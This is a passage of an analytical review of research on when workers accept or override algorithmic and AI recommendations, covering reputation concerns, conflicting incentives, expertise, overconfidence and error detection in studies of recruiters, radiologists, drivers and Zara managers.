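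Once an algorithm is available, the manager would like high-skill workers to keep using their hunches and low-skill workers to copy the recommendation. Workers would then be right 82.5% of the time on average. But if only high-skill workers ever override the algorithm, any override proves high skill, even when the worker's forecast turns out wrong. By contrast, the manager would put only a 47% probability on high skill for a worker who agrees with the algorithm and is right. Low-skill workers would therefore start overriding too.

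Weitzner shows that there is one stable outcome in which forecasts still give the manager information about skill. High-skill workers always report their hunches. Low-skill workers accept the recommendation when it matches their hunch, and when it conflicts, they sometimes override it. If they rarely did so, an override would be strong evidence of skill and more of them would try it. If they did it all the time, it would be weak evidence and not worth the risk of being wrong. With the numbers above, the balance comes when they accept about 34% of conflicting recommendations. The manager's belief that a worker is high-skill is then:

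| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the algorithm | 55% | 14% |
| Overrode the algorithm | 69% | 27% |

When a low-skill worker's hunch conflicts with the algorithm, the hunch is right one time in three, because the probability that only the hunch is right is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 and the probability that only the algorithm is right is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The manager's average belief is (1/3) × 69% + (2/3) × 27% ≈ 41% if the worker overrides the algorithm and (2/3) × 55% + (1/3) × 14% ≈ 41% if the worker accepts its recommendation. Overriding therefore leaves the worker's reputation about the same on average, although it halves the chance of being right.

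Across both kinds of worker, forecasts are right about 77.5% of the time, compared with 75% without the algorithm, which is about a third of the possible benefit to the firm. The algorithm helps less in Weitzner's own example, where low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers accept only about 1.5% of conflicting recommendations, and average accuracy is 58.5%, so the firm would do better using the algorithm without workers.

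The model also predicts that workers override the algorithm more often when it is less accurate, even if it is still better than a low-skill worker. They do so because an override is then less likely to be a mistake, and because high-skill workers disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, which makes an override a more believable sign of skill.

The worker in this model earns nothing directly for accuracy, but the model can be extended to include a bonus for correct forecasts. Suppose being known for certain as high-skill is worth £300 more to the worker than being known as low-skill. If low-skill workers always accepted conflicting advice, any one of them could gain about £196 in reputation by overriding it. Overriding lowers the chance of a correct forecast from two-thirds to one-third, so the worker loses only a third of the bonus on average. The bonus would therefore have to be about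 £590 for a single forecast to make low-skill workers always accept. A bonus of £120 would raise the share of conflicting recommendations they accept from 34% to 60%.

These figures assume that the manager knows nothing else about the worker. After fifty forecasts, a manager can count how many were right and learns much less from an override. Weitzner considers letting only the worker see the recommendation, so that the manager can't compare it with the worker's forecast. But colleagues or outside specialists usually build the algorithm, so the worker is unlikely to be the only person with access to it. Asking workers for their own forecast and leaving the final one to the manager doesn't help either, because low-skill workers would still have a reason to report their hunches.

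Overconfident workers also override good advice, with no thought for their reputation. To separate the two motives, researchers have to change who is watching.

### What happens when someone is watching

Almog did this in two experiments. In both, people sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. They chose a category, saw the AI's answer, and could then keep their own or switch. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. In the second experiment, the AI was VGG-19, an image-recognition network far older than current systems but still much more accurate than the participants, whose first answers were right about half the time.

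For the first experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 US residents on Prolific. Everyone received $7, plus $5 if one randomly drawn answer was right. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two at the end to learn whether they had won the $5. Half learned in advance that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

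In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers, one of whom later withdrew, on Upwork, a site where companies find people for short contracts. Each earned $10, and 30% would be chosen for a second contract at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. One group learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

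In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people whose use of the AI stayed private, and the second is for people who expected someone to see it.

| | Prolific experiment | Upwork experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 44.0% → 39.5% | 30.5% → 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% → 71.8% | 64.0% → 56.0% |
| First answer right | 46.8% → 47.3% | 55.3% → 56.1% |
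| Final answer right | 80.9% → 78.2% | 79.1% → 76.4% |

Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 2.7 points in both. First answers did not change significantly, so the loss came from rejecting good advice.

On Prolific, the people who expected a review had no financial reason to use the AI less. They got about 1.35 fewer pictures right, which cost them roughly 14 cents of expected bonus. People will evidently give up a little money to avoid seeming to depend on an AI in front of a stranger, but we can't tell from this experiment what they would do with a month's salary at stake. Discomfort seems to be part of the reason. In the reviewed group, 42 of 110 people said the coming call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group.

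The effect on Prolific came mainly from participants who were not white, and white participants showed no response. Almog presents this difference as exploratory, and it may well have been due to chance, since the effect among freelancers on Upwork was similar across ethnic groups, sexes and levels of experience on the site.

The Upwork experiment is closer to a real job because workers' future earnings depended on the specialist's opinion. It is also a harder test of the theory because Almog told the freelancers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same AI-assisted task again. Anyone who believed this had good reason to use the AI well. A third group also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on the site. They cut their use of the AI by as much as the others, and several said the reassurance had raised expectations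 they wanted to meet.

The freelancers who expected to be watched spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but did not improve it. They also did no better than chance at choosing which additional advice to reject. The AI raised accuracy by 23.8 points in the private group. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of that group's switches, the gain fell to 20.4 points, almost the same as the 20.3 points in the other groups.

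Almog also let the freelancers choose a compliment for their public profile, about their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Only 12% chose confidence when the feedback was not going to mention AI, compared with 26% when it would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy.

That fear has some basis. In the second job, 93 of the returning freelancers scored 20 profiles of other workers, and stood to earn more if they gave high scores to people who then did well. An extra point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1, and an extra point of AI use lowered it by 0.36, so switching to the AI's answer three more times lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one more picture wrong. Some of this penalty may be sensible, since a worker who reaches the same accuracy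 with less help has probably made better first guesses. But no freelancer working alone was as accurate as the AI, which would also be available in the next job.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty changes decisions. A worker should switch whenever

confidence in own answer ≤ AI's accuracy − penalty

where the penalty is the evaluator's weight on AI use divided by the weight on accuracy. With no penalty, a worker should keep an answer only when more than 85% sure of it. With the freelancers' own penalty of 0.36, the threshold falls to 0.85 − 0.36 = 49%, so someone who is 60% sure rejects advice that is 85% accurate. If the evaluator cared twice as much about accuracy, the penalty would halve and the threshold would rise to 67%. Greater rewards for accuracy can therefore reduce the problem, as in Weitzner's model, but they don't remove it.

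Neither experiment varied pay, so neither measured how reputation compares with a bonus. Reputation also explains only a small part of why freelancers overrode the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, freelancers whose choices were private still kept their own answer 36% of the time, compared with 44% for those who expected someone to see their choices.

Other evidence comes from jobs where several things change at once. Almog cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), who found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. But that scrutiny was strongest near re-election, when the judges' career incentives changed too. Almog also cites Grimon and Mills (2025), who found that a prediction tool improved the work of child protection staff. Managers encouraged the staff to consult the tool in team meetings and trained them to recognize what they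 knew that the tool did not. The encouragement may have removed the stigma of using the tool, though the training alone could explain the gain. Being watched also differs from having to justify an answer, as Ashton required some participants to do, and from feeling accountable for the outcome, which may matter more to senior staff.

### When the recommendation serves a different goal

A worker may ignore a recommendation because it is good for the firm and bad for the worker. Three field studies describe jobs in which this could happen. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers drivers on a large Asian ridesharing platform. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019; published in *Management Science* in 2021) reports an experiment with workers who stock drinks machines in the Tokyo area. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analyses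 the prices that managers at the clothing chain Zara set during clearance sales.

| | Drivers | Drinks-machine workers | Zara's country managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for | Their own rides | Higher sales | Revenue |
| The algorithm aimed at | Efficiency across the platform | Sales revenue | Clearance revenue |
| How often they followed it | Often resisted it | On average, they did not | 61.0% of prices where Zara owned the stores, 46.4% in franchises |
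| What went with more acceptance | Driving experience and good results from the advice | Building the workers' forecasts into the algorithm | Showing last year's result beside this year's |

None of the three studies randomly varied rewards. Kawaguchi's experiment changed the advice, the ridesharing study followed a rollout, and Zara changed its software for all managers at the same time.

The conflict of goals is clearest for the drivers. The algorithm recommended where they should go next in order to spread cars across the city. Suppose a driver can expect to earn 30 yuan in the next hour by staying in the centre and 25 yuan by driving out to a suburb with too few cars. The move might earn the platform an extra 10 yuan from rides, but the driver would lose 5. Overriding the recommendation is then the right choice for the driver, so calling it algorithm aversion is misleading. *Algorithm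 Aversion* identifies such misaligned incentives, and the confusion they cause, as a general obstacle for algorithms with system-wide aims.

The study concentrates on two other reasons for overriding recommendations. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it went against their own experience of that place at that time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else. Copying other drivers can be reasonable for someone who is unsure, but if all the drivers in an area head for the same busy street, most of them will wait. Liu and colleagues found that drivers copied their peers less as they gained experience and as the advice turned out well, and they suggest that platforms adapt incentives to individual drivers.

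Drivers do seem more willing to follow advice when they expect it to earn them more. *i-Rebalance* (2024) describes interviews with 99 drivers for DiDi, a Chinese ridesharing company, who were less likely to reject a recommendation when its expected income was higher. But they were responding to scenarios, and drivers might trust the income forecast less when they are actually looking for passengers.

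The bonus gave the workers who stocked the drinks machines a reason to follow the algorithm. Each week, the algorithm recommended which drinks to put in each machine, then learned from that week's sales. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because most workers ignored its advice. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published two summaries of the study. The first, HKUST (2022), reports that the workers mainly blamed the extra work.

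Here, accepting advice takes more work than ignoring it, the reverse of the effort model, because the worker who accepts has to swap the drinks. If a new drink would add 1,000 yen a week to a machine's sales and the worker earns 2% of that, the reward is 20 yen a week, and few people would swap drinks for that little. Workers who did adopt the advice avoided the busiest machines, where a better choice of drinks would plausibly have mattered most.

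Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. After that, workers followed the algorithm somewhat more. High performers had ignored it more than others, but now they were more likely than others to follow it. HKUST (2023) calls the overall effect slight. Part of it may have arisen only because advice that starts from a worker's own forecast will more often match what the worker would have done anyway. The comparisons between kinds of worker did not come from the experiment, so they may reflect other differences between the workers.

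At Zara, one manager for each country set the clearance prices, usually every week. A 2008 trial of software that recommended these prices had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and the managers' pay was proportional to revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations. Yet in the winter sales of 2010 they changed 39% of the recommended prices where Zara owned the stores and 54% in franchise countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that a conflict between the managers' pay and the software's goal did not cause this.

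The managers were still working to an older target. Before the software, they usually aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock by the end of the sale, and they cut prices whenever it looked unlikely to run out. But selling more of the stock can bring in less money. If a shop has 100 coats left and can sell 60 at €40 or all 100 at €20, the first price brings in €2,400 and the second only €2,000. The software would keep the higher price, but a manager who dislikes leftover stock would cut it. The data fit this explanation. The software's median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. For each extra week that a product would take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the price.

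Reputation may have played a part too. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores, who worked together at headquarters in Spain, overrode the software more often, while franchise managers, who worked apart, overrode it slightly less often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers had no colleagues nearby to whom they had to "prove themselves worthy". But the managers at headquarters followed the software more often overall, so working among colleagues did not make them more averse to it in general.

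Zara tried to change the target that managers had in mind without changing their pay. In summer 2011 the software began to show each manager a score, the revenue from the sale so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This made no clear difference to how often managers followed the recommendations. A year later the software also showed the manager's own score for the same products in the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the change among managers of Zara's own stores. A score of 45 is hard to judge by itself, but a manager who scored 50 last year can see that it is bad.

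The managers at headquarters are an imperfect comparison group because they got the new screens at the same time as everyone else and had helped to design them. Among franchise managers, adherence to the software rose by 15.3 points for those who had followed it least and fell by 4.7 points for those who had followed it most. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again, which explains some of this change but not the rise in the average. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also found that the revenue score was higher overall in 2013 than in 2010, but by then managers had three more years of practice with the software, and the clothes and customers had changed.

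## The view that experienced people reject good advice

Zara's managers were still working to a target they had learned before the software arrived. Some researchers think experience itself makes people override good recommendations, even when nobody is watching and no target conflicts with the advice. On this view, people who know a domain trust their own judgement and give little weight to advice from humans or machines, which makes them less accurate when the advice is better than their judgement.

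Professionals often ignore tools that work. Sieck and Arkes describe a highly accurate formula from 1987 that used seven facts about each patient to help emergency doctors tell who had acute heart disease. Once doctors could choose whether to use it, they did so for only 2.8% of patients. In a 2001 survey, 96% of American emergency physicians knew of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a simple aid for diagnosing fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. These figures include no novices for comparison, so they don't show that experience is the cause. Busy doctors may skip a formula just because it takes time.

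### Baseball knowledge and a simple rule

Arkes and colleagues compared more and less knowledgeable people in another of their 1986 experiments. They gave participants a quiz on the rules of baseball, then showed them three players for each of 19 years and asked which one had won that year's Most Valuable Player award. For each player, participants saw three batting statistics and the team's place in the standings. They also learned that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be correct about 75% of the time.

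People who did well on the quiz were more confident, but they followed this rule less and picked significantly fewer winners.

Overriding the rule is harder in the baseball task than in the honours task. The honours formula predicts yes or no, so spotting an error also gives the right answer. A baseball fan who correctly doubts the rule still has to choose between the other two players. If the fan has to guess between them, overriding improves accuracy only when the rule is wrong in more than two-thirds of the cases the fan overrides, compared with more than half in the honours task. The baseball rule is wrong in only a quarter of all cases.

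The quiz tested knowledge of the rules of baseball, which may be of little use in predicting who wins an award. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce, and note that claims to expertise are only modestly related to performance. By that definition, the fans who did well on the quiz were not experts at this task. The experiment is good evidence that people familiar with a subject can neglect a useful decision rule, but weaker evidence about people who are skilled at the decision itself.

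### Discounting advice from everyone

Logg and colleagues recruited 70 professionals in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 online workers for their fourth experiment. The professionals reported making forecasts at work more often, with an average rating of 3.73 out of 7, compared with 2.29 for the online workers. Everyone answered four questions, saw advice, and could then revise their answers. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

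More accurate forecasts earned more raffle entries, so both groups had a form of performance pay, but the online workers could win $10 while the professionals could win an iPad. Logg and colleagues did not vary pay within either group, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus changes how professionals treat advice.

| Question | Advice | Outcome | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
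| How much does the person in this photograph weigh? | 163 lb | 164 lb | |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% likely | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK trigger Article 50, the formal step for leaving the EU, before July 2017? | 54% likely | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

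The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 0.30 typical in earlier research. The gap between the two groups was 0.60 of a standard deviation. The professionals lacked the online workers' preference for algorithms, but they did not show algorithm aversion in the sense of trusting machines less than people.

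Someone who knows much more than the adviser is right to give the advice little weight. If the person's errors and the adviser's are unrelated, a weight of 0.30 is correct when the person's own estimate is 2.3 times as precise as the advice. Such an advantage is implausible for the photograph question, where the advice was off by one pound and experience in national security doesn't help. It is more plausible for the question about cyber sanctions, where some professionals may have known things that the forecasters behind the advice did not.

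Logg and colleagues report that discounting cost the professionals accuracy. They scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". For the Tesla advice, that is

0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and answering 50% scores 0.5. The professionals and the online workers were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the online workers were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues think this is because the professionals neglected the algorithm's advice.

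This explanation is hard to accept without more evidence, because whether the advice helped depends on people's initial forecasts, which may have differed between the two groups. Someone who copied all three recommended forecasts would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. A person who started at 50% on each question and moved halfway to the advice would have worsened from 0.50 to 0.55. But a person who started at 70% for Tesla, 50% for the sanctions and 40% for Article 50 would have improved from 0.73 to 0.64 by moving halfway.

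The sanctions also came three days before the deadline. If governments had waited until 1 January, the advice would have averaged 0.18 instead of 0.68, and ignoring it would have been a much clearer mistake. Three events are too few to judge how good the advice was.

The professionals were also older than the online workers, with an average age of 46 compared with 39, and 67 of the 70 were men, while about half the online workers were women. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the samples probably differed in much more than expertise.

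Novices also discount good advice. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. An average of that many guesses should be much more accurate than one person's guess, so participants should have moved their own estimates nearly all the way to the algorithm's. They moved them about a third of the way. Experience may therefore strengthen a habit most people already have.

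Experienced investors showed a similar pattern in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with the language model GPT-5.4, which argued for a particular order, and then rank the companies again. They measured disagreement by adding up the number of places between each company's position in the participant's ranking and in the AI's, which gives 0, 2 or 4. Before the discussion, the average was 2.65.

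The 88 people who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved 0.96 towards the AI's ranking, and the 152 beginners and intermediates moved 1.40. About 39% of the advanced and expert investors changed their ranking at all, compared with 52% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the researchers treat the analysis as exploratory because their main question was whether personalised arguments sway people.

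The experienced investors don't seem to have disliked the AI. They thought its ranking about as likely to be right as the others did (5.39 against 5.41 out of 7) and rated the AI higher for sincerity and ethics (5.46 against 4.75 out of 7), but they changed their own rankings less in response and felt less influenced. This didn't make their rankings worse. The researchers had chosen companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order, and they assigned the AI's position by rotation, so its ranking contained no information about which company was best and it was sensible to give it little weight.

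### Believing oneself to be an expert

Another experiment used advice that was always sound, which makes it easier to tell when rejecting it is a mistake. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read a recommendation with reasons written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, and could then switch. The researchers counted the 115 people with the highest self-rated financial skill as experts.

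Half the participants, chosen at random, received a recommendation every time. The rest learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw only the message "No advice available." The researchers chose these two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option:

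| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI always gave advice, the self-rated experts switched about half as often as everyone else. The gap narrowed when the AI sometimes gave no advice, mostly because the experts switched more often. The others switched less often, but that small drop could be chance.

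Refusing the AI's advice did no harm when a participant had already picked one of the good options, because the AI then recommended the other. Experts' responses after a poor first choice are therefore more informative. Before the AI first withheld advice, experts in the two groups accepted correction at similar rates (60.6% and 56.7%). Later, the rate was 67.2% among those who had experienced a silence and 41.4% among those with constant advice. Experts with constant advice thus kept a poor answer nearly three times in five, although the AI had explained why another was better. This is the most direct evidence here for the view that people who think of themselves as experts reject good advice, but it rests on only 182 answers, and the fall from 56.7% to 41.4% is not quite statistically significant.

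Wolczynski and colleagues also tested actual skill, replacing self-rated expertise with the accuracy of people's first answers. Accuracy did not predict who became more receptive after a silence. This suggests that people's belief in their skill matters more than their actual skill, although a handful of decisions is a noisy measure of skill.

The researchers attribute this to experts tiring of comparing each recommendation with their own view. Experts who had experienced the silences did report less mental burden (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The silences also meant that experts missed sound advice. A real system would presumably stay silent when it was unsure, and experts might respond to that differently.

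### Why knowledge might lead people to discount advice

The usual explanation is overconfidence. Someone who overrates their own accuracy will give advice too little weight even if they judge the adviser fairly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that selective memory contributes to overconfidence, because people remember and retell the unorthodox decisions that worked and forget the ones that failed. In a 1996 study of financial analysts, those who were more confident before a forecasting task relied less on a decision aid.

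That study shows only a correlation, but Sieck and Arkes provide causal evidence. In their experiment on jurors, reducing students' overconfidence made them use the equation more, which shows that overconfidence leads people to neglect a good rule. The students were not experts, though, so the experiment does not show that experience makes people overconfident.

Experience can make people better judges of their own accuracy. In a 1987 study, expert bridge players estimated their chances of making a contract very accurately, while less experienced players were overconfident. In another experiment, people who had studied 240 fictitious patients made more correct diagnoses than people who had studied 80, but were no more confident. Bridge players find out within minutes whether they were right, whereas someone who forecasts political events may wait years. Experience probably produces overconfidence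 mainly where people seldom learn how their decisions turned out. Even regular feedback doesn't always help, though, as Sieck and Arkes's earlier experiments with students showed.

People may also discount advice because they know the reasons for their own view but see only the adviser's conclusion. Experts usually have more reasons for their views, so those views feel better supported to them, even if the adviser's reasons are just as good. Unlike overconfidence, this explanation doesn't require people to believe they are generally better than others.

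The third experiment by Logg and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. Its 403 participants had to estimate where a US state ranked for departing air passengers, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. First, they chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Participants made this choice before they had seen any information about the state, so they had no reasons for an estimate yet, and something else must explain the 22-point difference. Overconfidence may well explain it, because people rated their own future estimates above another participant's (2.86 against 2.53). They may also have wanted to decide for themselves.

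The experiment in which the AI sometimes gave no recommendation also counts against the idea that experts discount advice only because they can't see the reasons for it. The AI explained every recommendation it gave, and self-rated experts still rejected many good ones. The explanations may have helped somewhat, though, since no participants received recommendations without them for comparison.

People may also reject an aid for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An auditor may think that leaving bond ratings to a formula would neglect a professional duty, or may worry about looking dispensable. Sieck and Arkes point out that if such motives were the cause, reducing overconfidence would not help, because people would find another justification for ignoring the aid. The students in their study used the equation more once their overconfidence was reduced, so beliefs about accuracy mattered at least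 for them.

Experts may also believe that the algorithm lacks relevant information. Suppose that a formula diagnoses 87% of patients correctly and a doctor 74%. The doctor can accept both figures and still think that the formula is wrong about this patient. Experts are sometimes right that information is missing. The baseball rule ignored the batting statistics, as any fan could see, so the 1986 experiment doesn't show whether fans overrated themselves or thought that the rule left out something important. The behavior of the Tokyo drinks-machine workers fits the second explanation better. High performers became more willing than others to follow the algorithm once it used the workers' own sales forecasts, though its recommendations may simply have been closer to their own judgments by then.

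Knowing that a formula misses things helps only people who can tell when those things matter. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, as with the honours formula, overriding the formula makes a doctor more accurate only if more than half of the answers she overrides are wrong, and this formula is wrong about only 13 patients in 100.

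## The view that experience lets people catch the algorithm's errors

A doctor who departs from an accurate formula has to know which of its answers are wrong, and the obvious way to learn this is through experience. On this view, inexperienced people accept wrong recommendations because they see nothing wrong with them. An organisation that wants a person to review an algorithm's output should therefore choose someone who knows the domain, since a novice's approval adds little.

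The effort model behind the bonus for solving cases makes this idea more exact. In that model, people accept advice if its accuracy is at least H − c / (g + b). Experience should raise a person's own accuracy (H) and lower the cost of effort (c). Suppose 6p is at stake (g + b) and the algorithm is right on 75% of cases. A novice who would be right 60% of the time after 2p worth of effort has a threshold of 26.7%, and so accepts the algorithm's advice. An expert who would be right 85% of the time after 0.5p worth of effort has a threshold of 76.7%, and so works the case out instead.

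Someone who gives little weight to any advice, like the national security professionals, also catches errors. To show that experienced people can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the evidence has to show how they treat each kind separately.

### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast images. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. There was no real AI, so the researchers could choose which suggestions were wrong. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience but had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of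 North America.

| | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column is also the rate at which each group accepted right suggestions, and it hardly changes with experience. The very experienced radiologists therefore caught more errors because they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as the view predicts, and not because they rejected more suggestions of both kinds. The second column gives only an upper limit on over-reliance, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. The inexperienced group accepted at most 80.2% of the wrong suggestions, and the very experienced group at most 54.5%.

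Inexperienced radiologists also had little confidence in their own rating skills, giving them a median score of two out of ten and the AI's accuracy a nine, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. A bonus for accuracy might not have made much difference to people with those beliefs. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have strengthened their trust in the AI.

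The wrong suggestions misled the experienced radiologists too, which Dratsch told RSNA was surprising. They were right on 82.3% of the images with a correct suggestion but only 45.5% of those with a wrong one. Some of that difference could come from the 12 images with wrong suggestions being harder. All 27 radiologists saw a suggestion on every image, so the experiment can't show how many of those 12 each group would have got right alone.

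The very experienced and inexperienced groups differ by 26 points, more than four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only five senior radiologists. Something other than years of experience may still explain the gap, because the senior radiologists could easily differ from their juniors in how often they read mammograms or which hospitals they work for. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups differ by only five points, about one standard error, so if experience helped, most of the benefit came late in a career.

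The same figures show when review by each group is worth having. Let R be the share of images a group gets right when the suggestion is right, and C the share when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, the group beats automatic acceptance when

a × R + (1 − a) × C > a

which simplifies to

a < C / (1 − R + C)

For the very experienced radiologists, the AI accuracy above which automatic acceptance does better is 0.455 / (0.177 + 0.455) = 72%. This limit is 57% for the moderately experienced group and 49% for the inexperienced one. The pretend AI was right on 70% of the 40 test images, while the very experienced group got about 71% right and the inexperienced group 62%. If the AI had been right more than 72% of the time, even the very experienced group would have done worse than automatic acceptance, because it overrode nearly 18% of correct suggestions.

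This calculation assumes that people respond to an AI the same way however accurate it is. It also counts every error equally, but a hospital would accept many needless follow-up scans to avoid missing one cancer.

A more recent paper, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), reports an experiment in which teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grading decision if they believed it came from an AI rather than a person. Grading is part of their job, but that experience did not prevent this.

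### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

If knowledge is what lets people catch errors, extra effort should help mainly those who have it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) instead models people who can always find the right answer if they make the effort to check. Suppose they check only when doing so raises their chance of being right by more than 15 percentage points. If the algorithm's signal makes them 80% sure, they check and are always right. If a better algorithm makes them 90% sure, they stop checking and are wrong one time in ten, so the improvement in the algorithm lowers joint accuracy. Undue distrust of the algorithm never lowers accuracy in this model, because it only makes people check more. That conclusion fails for anyone whose own checking leads to a worse answer.

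To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adults that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer.

The recruiters were randomly assigned to four groups. One had no AI, and the others received recommendations that were right for about 75%, about 85% or practically all of the applicants. The instructions stated the accuracy. The two imperfect algorithms were statistical models that software engineers had written for an earlier study, so their accuracy is not evidence about current systems. Recruiters judged four applicants without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they were right. The analysis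 uses the other 32 applicants, for whom recruiters got no feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The website measured recruiters' effort by recording their time and their clicks on buttons that revealed parts of each application. Time followed the predicted pattern. People without AI spent 20 seconds on each applicant, those with the 75% algorithm spent about 10 seconds longer, and those with the 85% algorithm spent slightly less than 20. Clicks did not differ significantly.

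Dell'Acqua reports that the gains from the weaker algorithm came mainly from more experienced recruiters. For each algorithm, the table shows the accuracy of comparable recruiters who had no AI plus the algorithm's estimated effect.

| Share of decisions right | No AI | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Near-perfect algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced recruiters | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
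| More experienced recruiters | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| All recruiters | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

With the weaker algorithm, experienced recruiters gained 3.1 points and the others 0.4, though both groups spent a similar amount of extra time on each applicant (10.9 and 9.2 seconds). This fits the idea that people need knowledge for extra effort to be useful. But the 2.7-point difference between the gains could easily be chance, since it is smaller than its standard error of about 3.1. Dell'Acqua analyses the two groups separately and does not test the difference.

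The main comparison is also fragile. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm were only one point more accurate than those with the 85% algorithm, not a significant difference (p = 0.52). The difference approaches significance only on a ten-point score that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls).

Experienced recruiters also overrode good advice. They followed the near-perfect algorithm on about 84% of applicants, compared with 87% for less experienced recruiters, although both groups had been told it was right more than 99% of the time. With the 85% algorithm, experienced recruiters would have gained almost 11 points by accepting all its recommendations. Their review matched or slightly beat automatic acceptance only with the 75% algorithm, with a margin of about one point. This happened despite a bonus for accuracy, but Dell'Acqua offered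 the bonus to everyone, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters accepted right and wrong recommendations, but the averages allow an estimate. People with the 75% algorithm followed it on 53.1% of applicants and were right on 75.4%. If w is the share of all decisions in which they accepted a wrong recommendation, then

(0.531 − w) + (0.25 − w) = 0.754

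and w is about 0.013. Out of 100 applicants, they would have accepted about one of the 25 wrong recommendations and overridden about 23 of the 75 right ones. The same sum for the 85% algorithm gives seven of 15 wrong recommendations accepted and 18 of 85 right ones overridden.

People who judged only 72% of applicants correctly on their own are unlikely to have caught 24 of 25 errors, especially since, according to the instructions, the algorithm's mistakes were on close calls. The inputs are adjusted averages and the algorithm's accuracy is approximate, so they probably missed more than one. Still, the estimate suggests that people with the weaker algorithm overrode more right advice as well as more wrong advice, and that the loss from rejecting right advice offset most of the gain from catching errors.

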